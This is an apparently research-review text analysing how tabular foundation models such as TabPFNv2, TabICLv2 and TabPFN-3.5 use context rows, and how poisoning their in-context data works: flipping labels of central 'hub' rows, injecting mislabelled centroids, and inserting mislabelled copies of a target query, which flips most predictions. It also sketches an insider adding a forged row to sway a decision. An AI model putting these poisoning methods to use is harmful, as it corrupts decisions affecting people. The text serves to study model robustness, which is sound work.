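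These results support the earlier doubt that a row's k-occurrence in the original table is a good guide to its weight. High intrinsic dimension, the usual cause of hubs, may also be largely absent inside TabPFNv2. Biloš and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of its layer-9 representations at about 4.4, and the data in earlier sections showed little hubness at such low dimensions. If some rows receive attention from many queries, the learned similarity may be responsible, for example by favouring long vectors.

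### Class means or nearest neighbours?

TabICLv2 has no layer like TabPFNv2's layer 9. Its attention is hardly related to distance, with rank correlations below 0.08 in every block, and it does not favour rows of the query's class after controlling for how close the rows are to the query. Making the attention uniform in all 12 blocks reduced accuracy from 86 to 57 per cent, but doing so in any one of the blocks that Biloš and colleagues tested reduced it by at most 2.3 points on average, so the other blocks can largely compensate for the loss of one.

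TabICLv2 gathers the rows of each class together. Averaging its final representations by class and giving each query the label of the nearest mean yields 85.4 per cent accuracy, only one point below the full model. A five-neighbour vote on the same representations yields 85.6 per cent. The nearest-mean labels match the full model's on 92 per cent of queries, and the five-neighbour labels match on 94 per cent.

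Much of this structure is already present after the first of the 12 main blocks, when a five-neighbour vote is right for 82.4 per cent of queries. The 12 blocks together contain about 95 per cent of the model's parameters.

Biloš and colleagues describe TabICLv2 as a class-mean classifier, but their accuracy figures fit a nearest-neighbour rule equally well. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single wrong label, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule copies that label to any query closest to the mislabelled point. The two rules make almost the same predictions when every class forms one compact, correctly labelled cluster, so tests on such data can hardly distinguish them.

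Flipping labels could distinguish between simple distance rules if it did not also change the model's representations. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* tested the class-mean rule while adding mislabelled copies of a query to the context. When one changed and one unchanged prediction are picked at random, the query whose prediction changed is closer to the wrong class's mean, relative to the mean of its true class, about 95 per cent of the time. But with one added copy, about a quarter of the queries whose predictions changed were closer to the mean of their true class. TabICLv2 makes its final decision by passing the query's representation through a small neural network, so no simple distance rule has to match it exactly.

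### Readouts that don't transfer

Biloš and colleagues also applied each rule to the other models' representations. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The linear head is a linear classifier trained on the representations of the context rows.

| Model | Own output | Attention vote | Five neighbours | Class means | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 61.7 |
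| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

The class-mean rule loses 33 points on TabPFNv2, and the attention vote loses 39 on TabICLv2. Some individual failures are extreme. On one ten-class set of handwritten digits, the attention vote on TabICLv2 was right for 4 per cent of queries, well below random guessing, while the full model reached 98 per cent.

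Part of the loss may come from the choice of layer. The class means for TabPFNv2 use its last layer, where the linear classifier from the layer-by-layer tests reached 60 per cent, compared with 78 per cent at layer 9. Choosing the best layer for each dataset raised the attention vote on TabICLv2 from 47 to 60 per cent, still 26 points below the full model.

The failed swaps show that models with almost the same accuracy can organise their representations very differently. Mitra is an intermediate case, because every rule in the table comes within about 9 points of Mitra's own output.

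### Right labels with the wrong confidence

The simple rules are much better at reproducing the models' labels than their probabilities. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the confidence of predictions and how often predictions with that confidence are right. It was 0.043 for TabPFNv2 and 0.201 for its attention vote. For TabICLv2 it was 0.042, compared with 0.115 for the five-neighbour vote and 0.463 for class means.

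A simple rule can choose the right label while getting the margin badly wrong, so its margin is a poor estimate of how many label flips the full model would withstand.

TabPFNv2's vote also matches the model's probabilities less closely when there are many classes. The average correlation between them was 0.93 for two classes, 0.88 for three to eight and 0.80 for ten. On three of the digit datasets, it was only between 0.71 and 0.76. Biloš and colleagues think that the feed-forward networks in the last three blocks account for the difference in these cases.

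The evidence is also limited by context size. On six of the larger datasets, the vote and TabPFNv2 chose the same label for 84 per cent of queries with 1,000 context rows and 86 per cent with about 1,500. This suggests that agreement doesn't fall quickly as the context grows, but it provides little evidence about tables with hundreds of thousands of rows.

Biloš and colleagues present the rules as descriptions of the models' input-output behaviour, without claiming that the networks carry out these calculations internally. The descriptions are useful because they predict which changes to the context should do damage, and one way to test these predictions is to flip the labels of hub rows.

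### What attention can learn in theory

Mathematical work on attention makes it less surprising that these models resemble nearest-neighbour rules. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a classical method from 1964, predicts a weighted average of the stored labels:

prediction = (the sum of K(q, x_i) × y_i) / (the sum of K(q, x_i)).

The kernel K measures similarity and usually falls with distance. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that softmax attention has the same form, with the exponential of a scaled dot product as its kernel. If all vectors have length 1, |q − x|² = 2 − 2q·x, so this kernel is a Gaussian function of distance multiplied by a constant, which cancels out.

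*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitably chosen parameters can compute the kernel average exactly, but not that training will find those parameters. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) addresses training in a simplified regression setting, where the functions to be learned have limited steepness. In that setting, pretraining amounts to choosing the kernel's bandwidth, which determines how far a point can be from the query and still receive substantial weight. Widening the kernel is like increasing k in a nearest-neighbour vote.

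*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can train a single softmax attention layer to follow the k = 1 rule. The training target is the label of the context point nearest the query. In the analysis, the layer's similarity score for a query q and context point x_i is essentially ξ × (q·x_i), and ξ keeps increasing during training. For points on a sphere, the nearest one has the largest dot product with the query, so the layer eventually puts all its weight on that point.

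The proof makes strong assumptions. The points are independent and spread uniformly over a sphere, their labels are uncorrelated with one another, and the context is large enough relative to the number of dimensions. The part of the layer that passes labels on is fixed, so training adjusts only the similarity. Training starts with all the similarity parameters at zero except for one that stops the query from attending to its own empty label.

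The training data in this theorem are uniform on a sphere, so they have no hubs. But Li and colleagues also proved that the trained layer still behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule on other data on the sphere, as long as the labels are bounded and points with different labels are rarely almost tied for nearest. Those data can cluster around one direction and contain hubs. The trained layer would then copy a hub's wrong label to the same queries as the k = 1 rule does.

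For larger k, *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a layer that runs several times and concentrates its attention on one neighbour at each step. The tabular models predict in a single pass, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports that, on simple classification tasks, a trained softmax layer gave almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent on a kernel model, with a step size that adapts to the context. If the kernel model starts at zero everywhere, one step on the squared error produces the prediction η × (the sum of K(q, x_i) × y_i), where η is the step size. Like the kernel average, this is a weighted sum of context labels, and the two are equal when η is 1 divided by the sum of the kernel values.

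### A vote by design

In the newer TabPFN-3, the attention vote is part of the design. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that, like TabICLv2, compresses each row into one vector before the main stage. In that stage, the context rows attend to one another and the query rows attend to the context rows. For classification, a retrieval decoder then calculates

w_i(q) = the average over all heads of softmax(query vector · key vector of row i / √D),

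where D is the length of these vectors and the softmax runs over all context rows. The probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it. Prior Labs call this soft nearest-neighbour retrieval.

Earlier TabPFN versions ended in a network with a fixed number of outputs, one for each possible class. The new decoder does not limit the number of classes, but the released model still handles at most 160 because other parts of it store a learned vector for each class label.

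Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on tables with up to a million rows. In such large contexts, softmax weights tend to spread out. If all rows but one have the same score, the remaining row gets half of the weight only when its score is higher by about the natural logarithm of the number of rows, which is 6.9 for 1,000 rows and 13.8 for a million. TabPFN-3 therefore rescales its attention according to the length of the context, which can keep the weight concentrated on a few rows even in a large table.

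*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 layers of the main stage on 272 datasets. On 72 of these, readouts fitted separately to each layer classified 82.2 per cent of queries correctly at layer 2 and 85.6 per cent at layer 23. About 72 per cent of predictions had settled on their final label by layer 9. The gap between a query's similarities to its two closest class means widened mainly in the last layers. The later layers improved accuracy most for queries in regions where the classes overlap, which are also the queries where a few flipped labels would be most likely to change a nearest-neighbour vote.

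The later version introduced in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has the same type of decoder. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* read the decoder's weights directly and found that their sum for each label matched the model's output probability to within 0.0001. The weights are averaged over six heads and, by default, over eight runs of the model with different preprocessing. Receiving all the weight in one head of one run would therefore give a row only 1/48 of the final vote.

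Even with the exact match, the effect of a label flip is harder to calculate. The earlier formula, in which a flip from the winner to the runner-up lowers the margin by 2w_i(q), applies when the weights depend only on features. In TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, the context labels also affect the row representations, and through them the weights. When the poisoning study placed a mislabelled copy of a query in the context, the other rows with that wrong label gained weight, while a correctly labelled copy made them lose weight. Flipping one label can therefore change the weights of rows whose own labels stay the same, and the margin can move by more or less than 2w_i(q).

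## Flipping the labels of hub rows in tabular foundation models

If tabular foundation models predict by comparing a query with labelled rows, wrong labels on the most central rows should hurt them more than models that work differently. Biloš and colleagues tested this with an attack they call hub poisoning, which ranks the context rows by centrality and flips the labels of the top 15 per cent. On real datasets, 80 per cent of the rows served as context and the rest as queries, so a table of 2,000 rows had 1,600 context rows, 240 of them with wrong labels.

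The main comparison used 24 datasets with five random splits each. Biloš and colleagues also trained two ordinary models from scratch on the same poisoned rows as baselines: XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | 84.5% | 3.7 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
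| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | 85.5% | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.8 |
| Mitra | 88.1% | 85.3% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| XGBoost (refit) | 86.3% | 81.5% | 4.8 | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| Neural network (refit) | 85.0% | 82.2% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

A repeat of the TabPFNv2 run gave a loss of 3.9 points. The intervals come from resampling the datasets and are probably a little too narrow, because five of the 24 datasets describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits with different features. Another dataset has purely random labels, so an attack can lower accuracy on it only by chance, and including it pulls every average slightly towards zero.

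Biloš and colleagues repeated the attack on 16 datasets with categorical columns, 12 of which were not in the main comparison. TabPFNv2 lost 2.4 points (interval 1.4 to 3.7) and TabICLv2 lost 2.8 (1.5 to 4.1). The losses are similar to those in the main comparison, but the order of the two models is reversed, so the small difference between them probably means little.

On the full set of 49 datasets, TabPFNv2 lost 2.6 points and XGBoost lost 4.6. In a separate run on the same datasets, the two released versions of Mitra lost 2.1 and 2.2 points. Ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, lost 1.2.

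### Did the readout make the difference?

Biloš and colleagues conclude that distance-based readouts are "uniquely sensitive" to wrong labels on hubs. Their main evidence is the comparison with the neural network, which lost 0.9 points less than TabPFNv2, 0.5 less than TabICLv2 and no less than Mitra. The intervals overlap almost completely. This doesn't rule out a real difference, because all the models were tested on the same datasets and an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower. The paper doesn't give that interval for this comparison.

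The XGBoost result is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. XGBoost has no distance-based readout, yet it lost more than any of the three foundation models, so the attack widened their lead over it. TabPFNv2's lead grew from 2.6 to 4.6 points on the 49 datasets, and TabICLv2's grew from 2.6 to 4.1 points on the 24 datasets.

Mitra's result is also hard to interpret. An attention vote best describes its predictions, as it does TabPFNv2's, so the two models should be about equally vulnerable to flipped hub labels. But Mitra's loss and both ends of its interval match the neural network's to the last printed digit, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

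A simpler explanation is that the damage depends on how closely a model fits individual labels. Ridge regression can't bend its border around scattered wrong labels, and it lost the least. The neural network stopped training when its accuracy on held-out context rows stopped improving, which limits how far it can memorise wrong labels. XGBoost could use up to 1,000 trees with up to nine levels each, enough to isolate small groups of mislabelled rows, and it lost the most. The foundation models fall between ridge regression and XGBoost. This explanation is also a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only a few models, some of them tested on different datasets.

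The comparison with ridge regression shows that the effect is modest. After hub flipping, Mitra was less accurate than ridge regression on 14 of the 49 datasets in its first version and 11 in its second. These counts were 6 and 7 after centroid injection, which hardly changed either method's average accuracy and so roughly indicates how they compare without an attack.

Biloš and colleagues also report a significance test within each model. For TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, hub flipping and a rank transform (which replaces each value by its rank in the column) together did more damage than centroid injection and a cube-root transform (p < 0.001). XGBoost shows the same pattern just as clearly, losing 4.8 points to hub flipping and 7.6 to the rank transform, but only 0.4 to centroid injection and nothing to the cube-root transform. The test shows that some attacks are stronger than others, which could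 be true whatever readout a model uses.

### Which rows were the hubs?

The paper describes the flipped rows in four ways. In the main text they are the points closest on average to all others, and elsewhere the points that receive the most attention. The appendix defines them as the points with the smallest average distance to their neighbours. In the list of settings they are the points with the highest neighbour degree, a k-occurrence computed inside the network by comparing layer-9 representations by cosine.

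These measures can select different rows, as the example of seven points on a line showed. An attacker who has only the table can calculate distances between raw features, but would also need a copy of the model to rank rows by its attention or its layer-9 representations.

The layer-9 version would also affect the comparison between models, because XGBoost and the refit neural network have no such layer. If Biloš and colleagues ranked the rows with TabPFNv2 and gave every model the same poisoned context, the attack targeted TabPFNv2 and affected the others only incidentally. A slightly larger loss for TabPFNv2 would then be expected even if its readout were no more fragile. Layer 9 may also contain few strong hubs, because its intrinsic dimension is low.

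None of the paper's attack tables includes a run that flips the same number of labels at random, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from choosing central rows and how much from having 15 per cent of the labels wrong. The closest substitute is a test that padded the context with randomly labelled rows, at levels called 2× and 4×. The first version of Mitra lost 4.9 and 7.5 points in these tests, compared with 2.1 from hub flipping. But padding adds new rows instead of relabelling existing ones, and it probably adds far more rows than hub flipping relabels.

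The other attacks that involve wrong labels had different budgets. Boundary poisoning flips every row within a set distance of the border between classes, so the number of flips varies from table to table. It lowered TabPFNv2's score by 1.7 points, TabICLv2's by 1.2 and Mitra's by 1.5. For the first two, that is less than half the drop from hub flipping. Without knowing the number of flips, we can't conclude from this that a central row is a better target than a row near the border.

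Centroid injection may be more informative about hubs, although Biloš and colleagues present it as a general corruption of the context. It adds wrongly labelled rows at the centre of each class, either three per class or 1 per cent of the context, whichever is larger. A two-class context of 1,000 rows therefore gets 20 extra rows, and a ten-class context of 1,600 gets 160. In high-dimensional data, a point at the centre of a cluster is about the strongest hub an attacker could create, and its wrong label could change many predictions in a vote based on raw distances. Yet none of the three foundation models lost more than 0.3 points on average, and the intervals include zero. One possible reason is that the added rows are not hubs under the similarity that the networks have learned. The networks may also give little weight to a few odd labels among many rows that contradict them.

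### Why most predictions survived

Even without a random control, we can give a possible reason why 15 per cent wrong labels reduced accuracy so little. Suppose a model takes an attention-weighted vote between two classes, and 15 per cent of the weight behind each label moves to the other label. An 80–20 vote then becomes 71–29, and the margin shrinks by a factor of 0.7, from 0.60 to 0.42. Evenly spread flips shrink every margin by this factor but don't change which label wins.

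To reverse the 80–20 vote, the flipped rows must shift a net 30 per cent of the total weight away from the winning label, which happens only if their weights at that query are unusually large.

The majority-vote formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of the damage. With two classes, unanimous neighbourhoods and five equal votes, flipping labels at random at a rate of 15 per cent changes 2.7 per cent of predictions. Flipping the rows with the highest k-occurrence instead should change many more. Even if every row's neighbours were picked at random, so that there were no real hubs, the top 15 per cent of rows would fill about 26 per cent of the places in neighbour lists at k = 5. If 26 per cent of votes were wrong, between 11 and 12 per cent of predictions would change, and strong hubs would increase that share further.

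The measured losses of 2 to 4 points are much closer to the figure for random flips. The flipped rows may have had little more influence on predictions than other rows, or the models may combine more votes than this calculation assumes. With 26 per cent of votes wrong, 4.1 per cent of predictions would change if each combined 11 equal votes, and 2.2 per cent if each combined 15. TabPFNv2 could plausibly combine that many, since each of its six heads at layer 9 spreads its weight over several rows and different heads can favour different rows. Both explanations may be partly right. The calculation also ignores that real tables have mixed neighbourhoods and often more than two classes.

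Pretraining may also help. An ideal network for tables with noisy labels would treat a single odd label among many consistent ones as probable noise, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule with fixed weights counts it in full.

### How the models cope with random wrong labels

Several studies of random label noise suggest that these models can tolerate even more wrong labels if the table is large or the task is easy. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, flipped up to 35 per cent of the labels in artificial two-class tables with 6,000 rows and 16 features, only two of which were informative. TabPFN's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, stayed high throughout.

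ROC-AUC is a lenient test of random flips because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a row is positive with probability p and a share ρ of labels flips at random, the probability of a positive label becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

As long as ρ is below one half, this keeps all rows in the same order. At ρ = 0.35, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.62 and 0.1 becomes 0.38. A model that learned these values perfectly would have the same ROC-AUC as before and, with a threshold at one half, the same predicted labels, but its confidence would be far too low. Accuracy falls because the model has to estimate a smaller difference from the same number of rows.

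Random label errors do less harm when the model has more rows. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the model of that name, tested random label noise between 10 and 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, the model nearly matched the best possible classifier once it had at least 5,000 rows. The contexts in the hub-flipping experiment had at most about 1,600 rows, and some had little more than 100, so random errors had less chance to average out.

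In the paper that introduced TabICLv2, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 50 per cent of the labels in six two-class datasets with random ones. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN with further training on real tables, were more robust to the noise than tree-based methods. When the classes are balanced, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so replacing 50 per cent of the labels makes only about 25 per cent of all labels wrong. XGBoost also lost more than the foundation models in the hub-flipping results, but the random-label results suggest that its larger loss there may have little to do with hubs.

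Flipping labels in only one direction can do more harm. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested how well TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL tell malicious traffic from benign in two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them malicious, and the attack relabelled some malicious rows as benign without ranking them by centrality. The table shows average accuracy over five trials.

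| Share of labels flipped | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% | – | – |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

Without flips, both models were more than 99.7 per cent accurate on both datasets. Such easy tasks probably have wide margins, which would explain why flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels barely reduced accuracy. At 20 per cent, TabPFN-2.5 lost about one percentage point or less, while TabICL lost 11 to 13. TabICL's results varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 7.3 points on CIC-IDS2017 and 6.1 on N-BaIoT.

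It isn't entirely clear whether the 20 per cent refers to the malicious rows or to the whole context. Nassiri and colleagues describe the attack as relabelling a fraction of the malicious rows, which would mean 200 flips. But they use the same scale for another attack in which the fraction refers to the whole context, which would mean 400. If a malicious query is surrounded by malicious rows, 20 per cent of its neighbours would be labelled benign in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A five-neighbour vote would then get about 6 or 32 per cent of such queries wrong. If there were 400 flips, TabICL may simply have been close to the point where the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

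XGBoost's accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent in these tests only because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on the original labels. This result shows what accuracy was possible without the attack, but not whether a model trained on the flipped labels would have done better than TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL.

### More damage than class means predict

TabICLv2's loss of 3.3 points needs a separate explanation. If the model assigned each query to the nearest class mean in a fixed set of features, flipping equal numbers of central rows in two similar classes would hardly move the border between them, as in the earlier example with a hundred points on each side.

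Biloš and colleagues don't break down the flips by class, so the flips may have been unbalanced. The most central 15 per cent of rows could come mostly from one class, for instance the more compact one. In the earlier example, with class means at 0 and 10, putting all 30 flips on points at A's mean would move the border from 5 to 3.8. A fixed class-mean rule could then lose several percentage points of accuracy.

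A more fundamental reason is that TabICLv2's features are not fixed. Qu and colleagues describe how a context row's label enters the network at the start. The network first turns each group of feature values into a vector, and then adds a learned vector for the row's label to every one of them:

new vector for cell (i, j) = old vector for cell (i, j) + vector for label y_i.

The network compresses the row into a single vector only after that. It then adds label information a second time, before the 12 main blocks, where the context rows influence one another and the queries. A flipped label can therefore change the representations of its own row, other rows and the queries before any class means are computed. Averaging at the end can't undo a change already made to a query's representation.

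Experiments by Biloš and colleagues confirm that the representations depend heavily on labels. When they replaced all label vectors with zeros, TabICLv2's accuracy fell by 44 points, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its representations fell from 81 to 12 per cent. Shuffling the labels reduced TabICLv2's accuracy to 50 per cent. Restoring the original output of the column-embedding stage, which comes before the second use of the labels, raised it only to 54 per cent, while restoring the representations after any of the three main blocks they tested brought it back to 89 per cent. Shuffled labels added in the second step are therefore enough to greatly reduce accuracy, even when the earlier representations are intact.

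These interventions all changed every label, so they don't show how much flipping one hub label shifts nearby representations. A direct test would compute all representations with the correct labels, flip the hub labels only when calculating the class means, and compare the loss with the full 3.3 points. If almost nothing were lost, the damage would have to come from the way labels shape the representations. The class-mean description may also be wrong, because a five-neighbour vote fits TabICLv2's predictions equally well. A hub's wrong label would affect such a vote more, provided the hub row stayed close to the same queries after the flip.

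### Newer models and larger tables

Biloš and colleagues left out TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-2.6 because the models' licences did not suit the analysis. Nassiri and colleagues did test TabPFN-2.5, but their attack did not target central rows. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 would allow a cleaner experiment, because their attention votes determine the output directly. A researcher could add up the weight each row receives over many queries, flip the labels of the rows with the largest totals, and compare the result with the same number of random flips. This would avoid having to guess which of the four definitions of a hub matters for the model's predictions.

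Larger contexts need separate tests because, although more rows help random errors average out, a single row can still determine nearby predictions if the model's attention is sharply focused. Qu and colleagues built a small two-dimensional example in which one class has a single row and the other has four clusters, and classified the 20 queries nearest to the single row. With TabICLv2's attention scaling, the network labelled all 20 correctly even when the other class had 15,000 rows. Without the scaling, its attention spread out and accuracy fell as that class grew. The single row's label was correct, but if it had been wrong, the same focused attention could have led the network to mislabel all 20 queries.

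## A few poison rows aimed at one query

Flipping the labels of 15 per cent of context rows lowered the accuracy of the tabular foundation models by only a few points. An attacker who wants to change one particular prediction needs far fewer rows. Suppose a k-nearest-neighbour vote with k = 10 uses a context of 2,400 rows to answer 1,000 queries. An average row is among the ten nearest neighbours of about 4 queries. A hub with ten times the average k-occurrence is among those of about 42, but supplies only one of the ten votes each time. A row with the same features as one query is at distance zero from it, so no other row can be closer, though it may not have a vote on any other query.

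### Copying the query into the context

Adem Alparslan tested poison rows aimed at a single query in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The study uses 30 two-class datasets with numerical features that TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 both classify well. It treats 1,480 rows in turn as the target, with contexts of 432 to 2,400 other rows. For each target, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that carried the wrong label. The attacker therefore must know the target's features and be able to write to the context, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

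Alparslan also trained three ordinary models from scratch on the same poisoned rows. The table shows the percentage of initially correct predictions that changed, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 53 | 79 | 94 | 99 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| Random forest (refit) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| CatBoost (refit) | 52 | 80 | 93 | 99 |
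| Logistic regression (refit) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

In a plain vote with k = 5, three copies always win. A single copy wins only if at least two of the four closest other rows already have the wrong label, which should be uncommon on datasets this easy. So one copy probably changes more predictions in the foundation models than in a five-neighbour vote.

The wrong label causes the change. When Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label, only one initially correct prediction changed across all models, datasets and numbers of copies. A single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79 per cent of TabICLv2's wrong predictions and 84 per cent of TabPFN-3.5's.

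Other queries were hardly affected. The ROC-AUC on the remaining test rows changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset. It changed more, by up to 0.089, for individual targets on three datasets with a rare class, where a handful of rows determines the score.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. In both foundation models, one copy changed every initially correct prediction on a set of eye-state recordings and none on a set of pulsar candidates. On the puma8NH dataset, two copies changed every such prediction in TabPFN-3.5, while three changed only 12 per cent in TabICLv2.

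### TabICLv2: the query's embedding turns

In TabICLv2's 12 main blocks, the query takes in label information from the context rows, including the copy. A small network with fixed parameters then predicts the label from the query's final embedding alone, so the copy can change the prediction only by changing that embedding.

Alparslan found that, for predictions that changed, the cosine between the embeddings with and without the attack averaged 0.78 with one copy and 0.51 with five, or angles of about 39 and 59 degrees. The class means hardly moved, with average cosines of at least 0.998. This is expected because the copy is only one of perhaps a thousand rows in its class.

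The query thus moves towards the wrong class's mean while the mean stays almost still. The query's cosine similarity to the wrong class's mean was on average 0.82 times its similarity to the true class's mean before the attack, and 1.05 times with one copy. For predictions that the attack did not change, this ratio rose only from 0.75 to 0.90.

This supports the earlier explanation that TabICLv2's losses under hub flipping come from wrong labels changing representations rather than shifting class means.

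The turn also gives the query new neighbours. Before the attack, an average of 1.1 of its 25 nearest genuine context rows had the wrong label. With one copy, the average rose to 20.7 for predictions that changed and 6.6 for those that didn't. These neighbours don't cause the predictions to change, because the final network receives only the query's embedding.

They do provide another way to compare the two simple descriptions of TabICLv2. With one copy, a majority vote of the 25 neighbours gives the wrong label for 93 per cent of the predictions that changed and the right label for 85 per cent of those that did not. The corresponding figures for the class-mean rule, averaged over datasets, are 74 and 96 per cent, so neither description is clearly better.

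Alparslan did not trace the turn block by block. Biloš and colleagues found that the early blocks matter most in the regression version of TabICLv2. Making attention uniform in the first block reduced the share of variance explained from 0.81 to 0.03, and in the second block to 0.19. It stayed at 0.55 or more when they did this in any later block. A query may therefore get most of the copy's information in the early blocks, but nobody has tested this under attack.

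### TabPFN-3.5: the copy recruits other rows

In TabPFN-3.5, the final attention weights are the vote, so they show exactly which rows support the wrong label. The next table gives the average percentage of the vote for each group of rows.

| Targets | Genuine rows, true label | Genuine rows, wrong label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by one copy: before | 89.0 | 11.0 | – |
| Changed by one copy: after | 23.5 | 45.5 | 31.0 |
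| Not changed by one copy: before | 97.4 | 2.6 | – |
| Not changed by one copy: after | 69.1 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Changed by three copies: before | 92.4 | 7.6 | – |
| Changed by three copies: after | 4.1 | 24.1 | 71.7 |

A single copy usually has the largest weight of any row, but it held more than half of the vote in only 11 per cent of the predictions it changed. The rest of the support came from genuine rows of the wrong class, whose combined weight roughly quadrupled. Three copies together held a majority in 87 per cent of the predictions they changed.

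In a fixed-weight vote, giving the copy 31 per cent of the vote would shrink every other row's weight in proportion. The wrong label would then have 31 + 0.69 × 11, or about 39 per cent, which is too little to change the average prediction. The wrong label's measured share was 76.5 per cent.

The copy's own weight also depends on its label, so features alone don't determine the weights. With the correct label, the copy received 12 per cent of the vote on average over all targets, less than the wrong-label copy received in either group in the table. Alparslan's measurements don't show whether the change comes from the query's representation, the context rows' representations or both.

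### Labels that change the weight of other labels

In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) found the same kind of interaction in regression, where the labels are numbers. Their example is a model that predicts a house price from nearby sales. The model could weight each sale only by the house's location and other features. Or it could give an unusually high price less weight when it stands alone and more when neighbouring houses were also expensive. In the second case, one label changes how much another counts, which they call joint processing.

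A natural test is to measure how the prediction responds to one label and whether that response changes when another label changes. But the software rescales all labels before the network receives them, and this can mislead the test. Consider the prediction

b + (the sum of a_i × y_i) + q × (the sum of y_i² − r²).

The rescaling always makes the squared labels sum to r², so the last term is zero for every input and the model is a fixed-weight sum. But its derivative with respect to y_i is a_i + 2q × y_i, so the weight seems to depend on the labels.

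Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a test that ignores such terms and the effects of transforming each label separately. All five foundation models they tested, including TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, still showed evidence of joint processing. Untrained networks with the same architecture showed much less of it, so the models seem to acquire it in training. Most of the interaction passed through the attention scores, since most of it disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues stopped labels from affecting these scores in the derivative calculation.

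### Is the model making a mistake?

Alparslan argues that the models' predictions are sound inferences from forged evidence. The predictions follow the copy's label, more copies strengthen the effect, and contrary evidence weakens it. For 17 targets, the context already contained at least one genuine duplicate with the correct label, and adding a single mislabelled copy changed none of those predictions. One target had 708 such duplicates. Most of the few targets whose predictions withstood five mislabelled copies also had a genuine duplicate.

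The models' predictions move in a sensible direction, but how far they should move depends on how the data arise. Suppose that a row's features fully determine its true label and that each recorded label is wrong with probability ε. One copy with the wrong label then multiplies the odds of that label by (1 − ε)/ε, and the prediction changes if the model originally gave that label a probability above ε. With ε = 5 per cent, an original probability of 11 per cent rises to 70 per cent, and one of 2.6 per cent rises to 34 per cent. TabPFN-3.5's averages rose to 76.5 and 30.9 per cent, which is roughly what these assumptions would justify.

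The assumption doesn't always hold, because two loan applicants with identical records may have different outcomes. In that case, one copy should count for less. The calculation also treats several copies as independent observations, although one attacker may have written them all.

### The same copies in trained models

The random forest's near-total failure follows from how it works. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random resample of the context, which has about a 63 per cent chance of including any given row. The trees grow until every leaf contains only one class. The target has the same features as its copy, so every tree that includes the copy puts the target in the same leaf and gives it the wrong label. In over 99 per cent of forests, more than half of the trees include the copy. In Alparslan's tests, only 16 of the forest's correct predictions stayed correct after one copy was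 added, and all 16 targets had a genuine duplicate with the correct label.

Logistic regression fits a single flat border to all the data, so one copy changed the probability of the true label by a median of only 0.003. But it also predicted less well without an attack, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICLv2 and 0.962 for TabPFN-3.5. These results support the earlier suggestion that wrong labels do more damage to models that fit individual labels closely.

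CatBoost was about as vulnerable as TabICLv2 on average, but on different datasets. On the pulsar data, one copy changed 59 per cent of CatBoost's correct predictions and none of either foundation model's. On a set of speech sounds, one copy changed 23 per cent of CatBoost's and 98 per cent of each foundation model's. The rank correlation of vulnerability across datasets was 0.80 between the two foundation models, but 0.10 and 0.21 between CatBoost and each of them. Because Alparslan chose datasets on which the foundation models do well, the averages don't establish which kind of model is more vulnerable in general.

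The foundation models differ more clearly in timing, because they need no retraining. If a model draws its context from a table that people are still editing, someone who records cases could add a copy of their own application with the outcome they want, then delete the row after the decision.

The study covers only exact copies, the easiest kind to find by checking for duplicates. It doesn't show how close a row has to be to have the same effect, or how well the attack works in contexts far larger than 2,400 rows.

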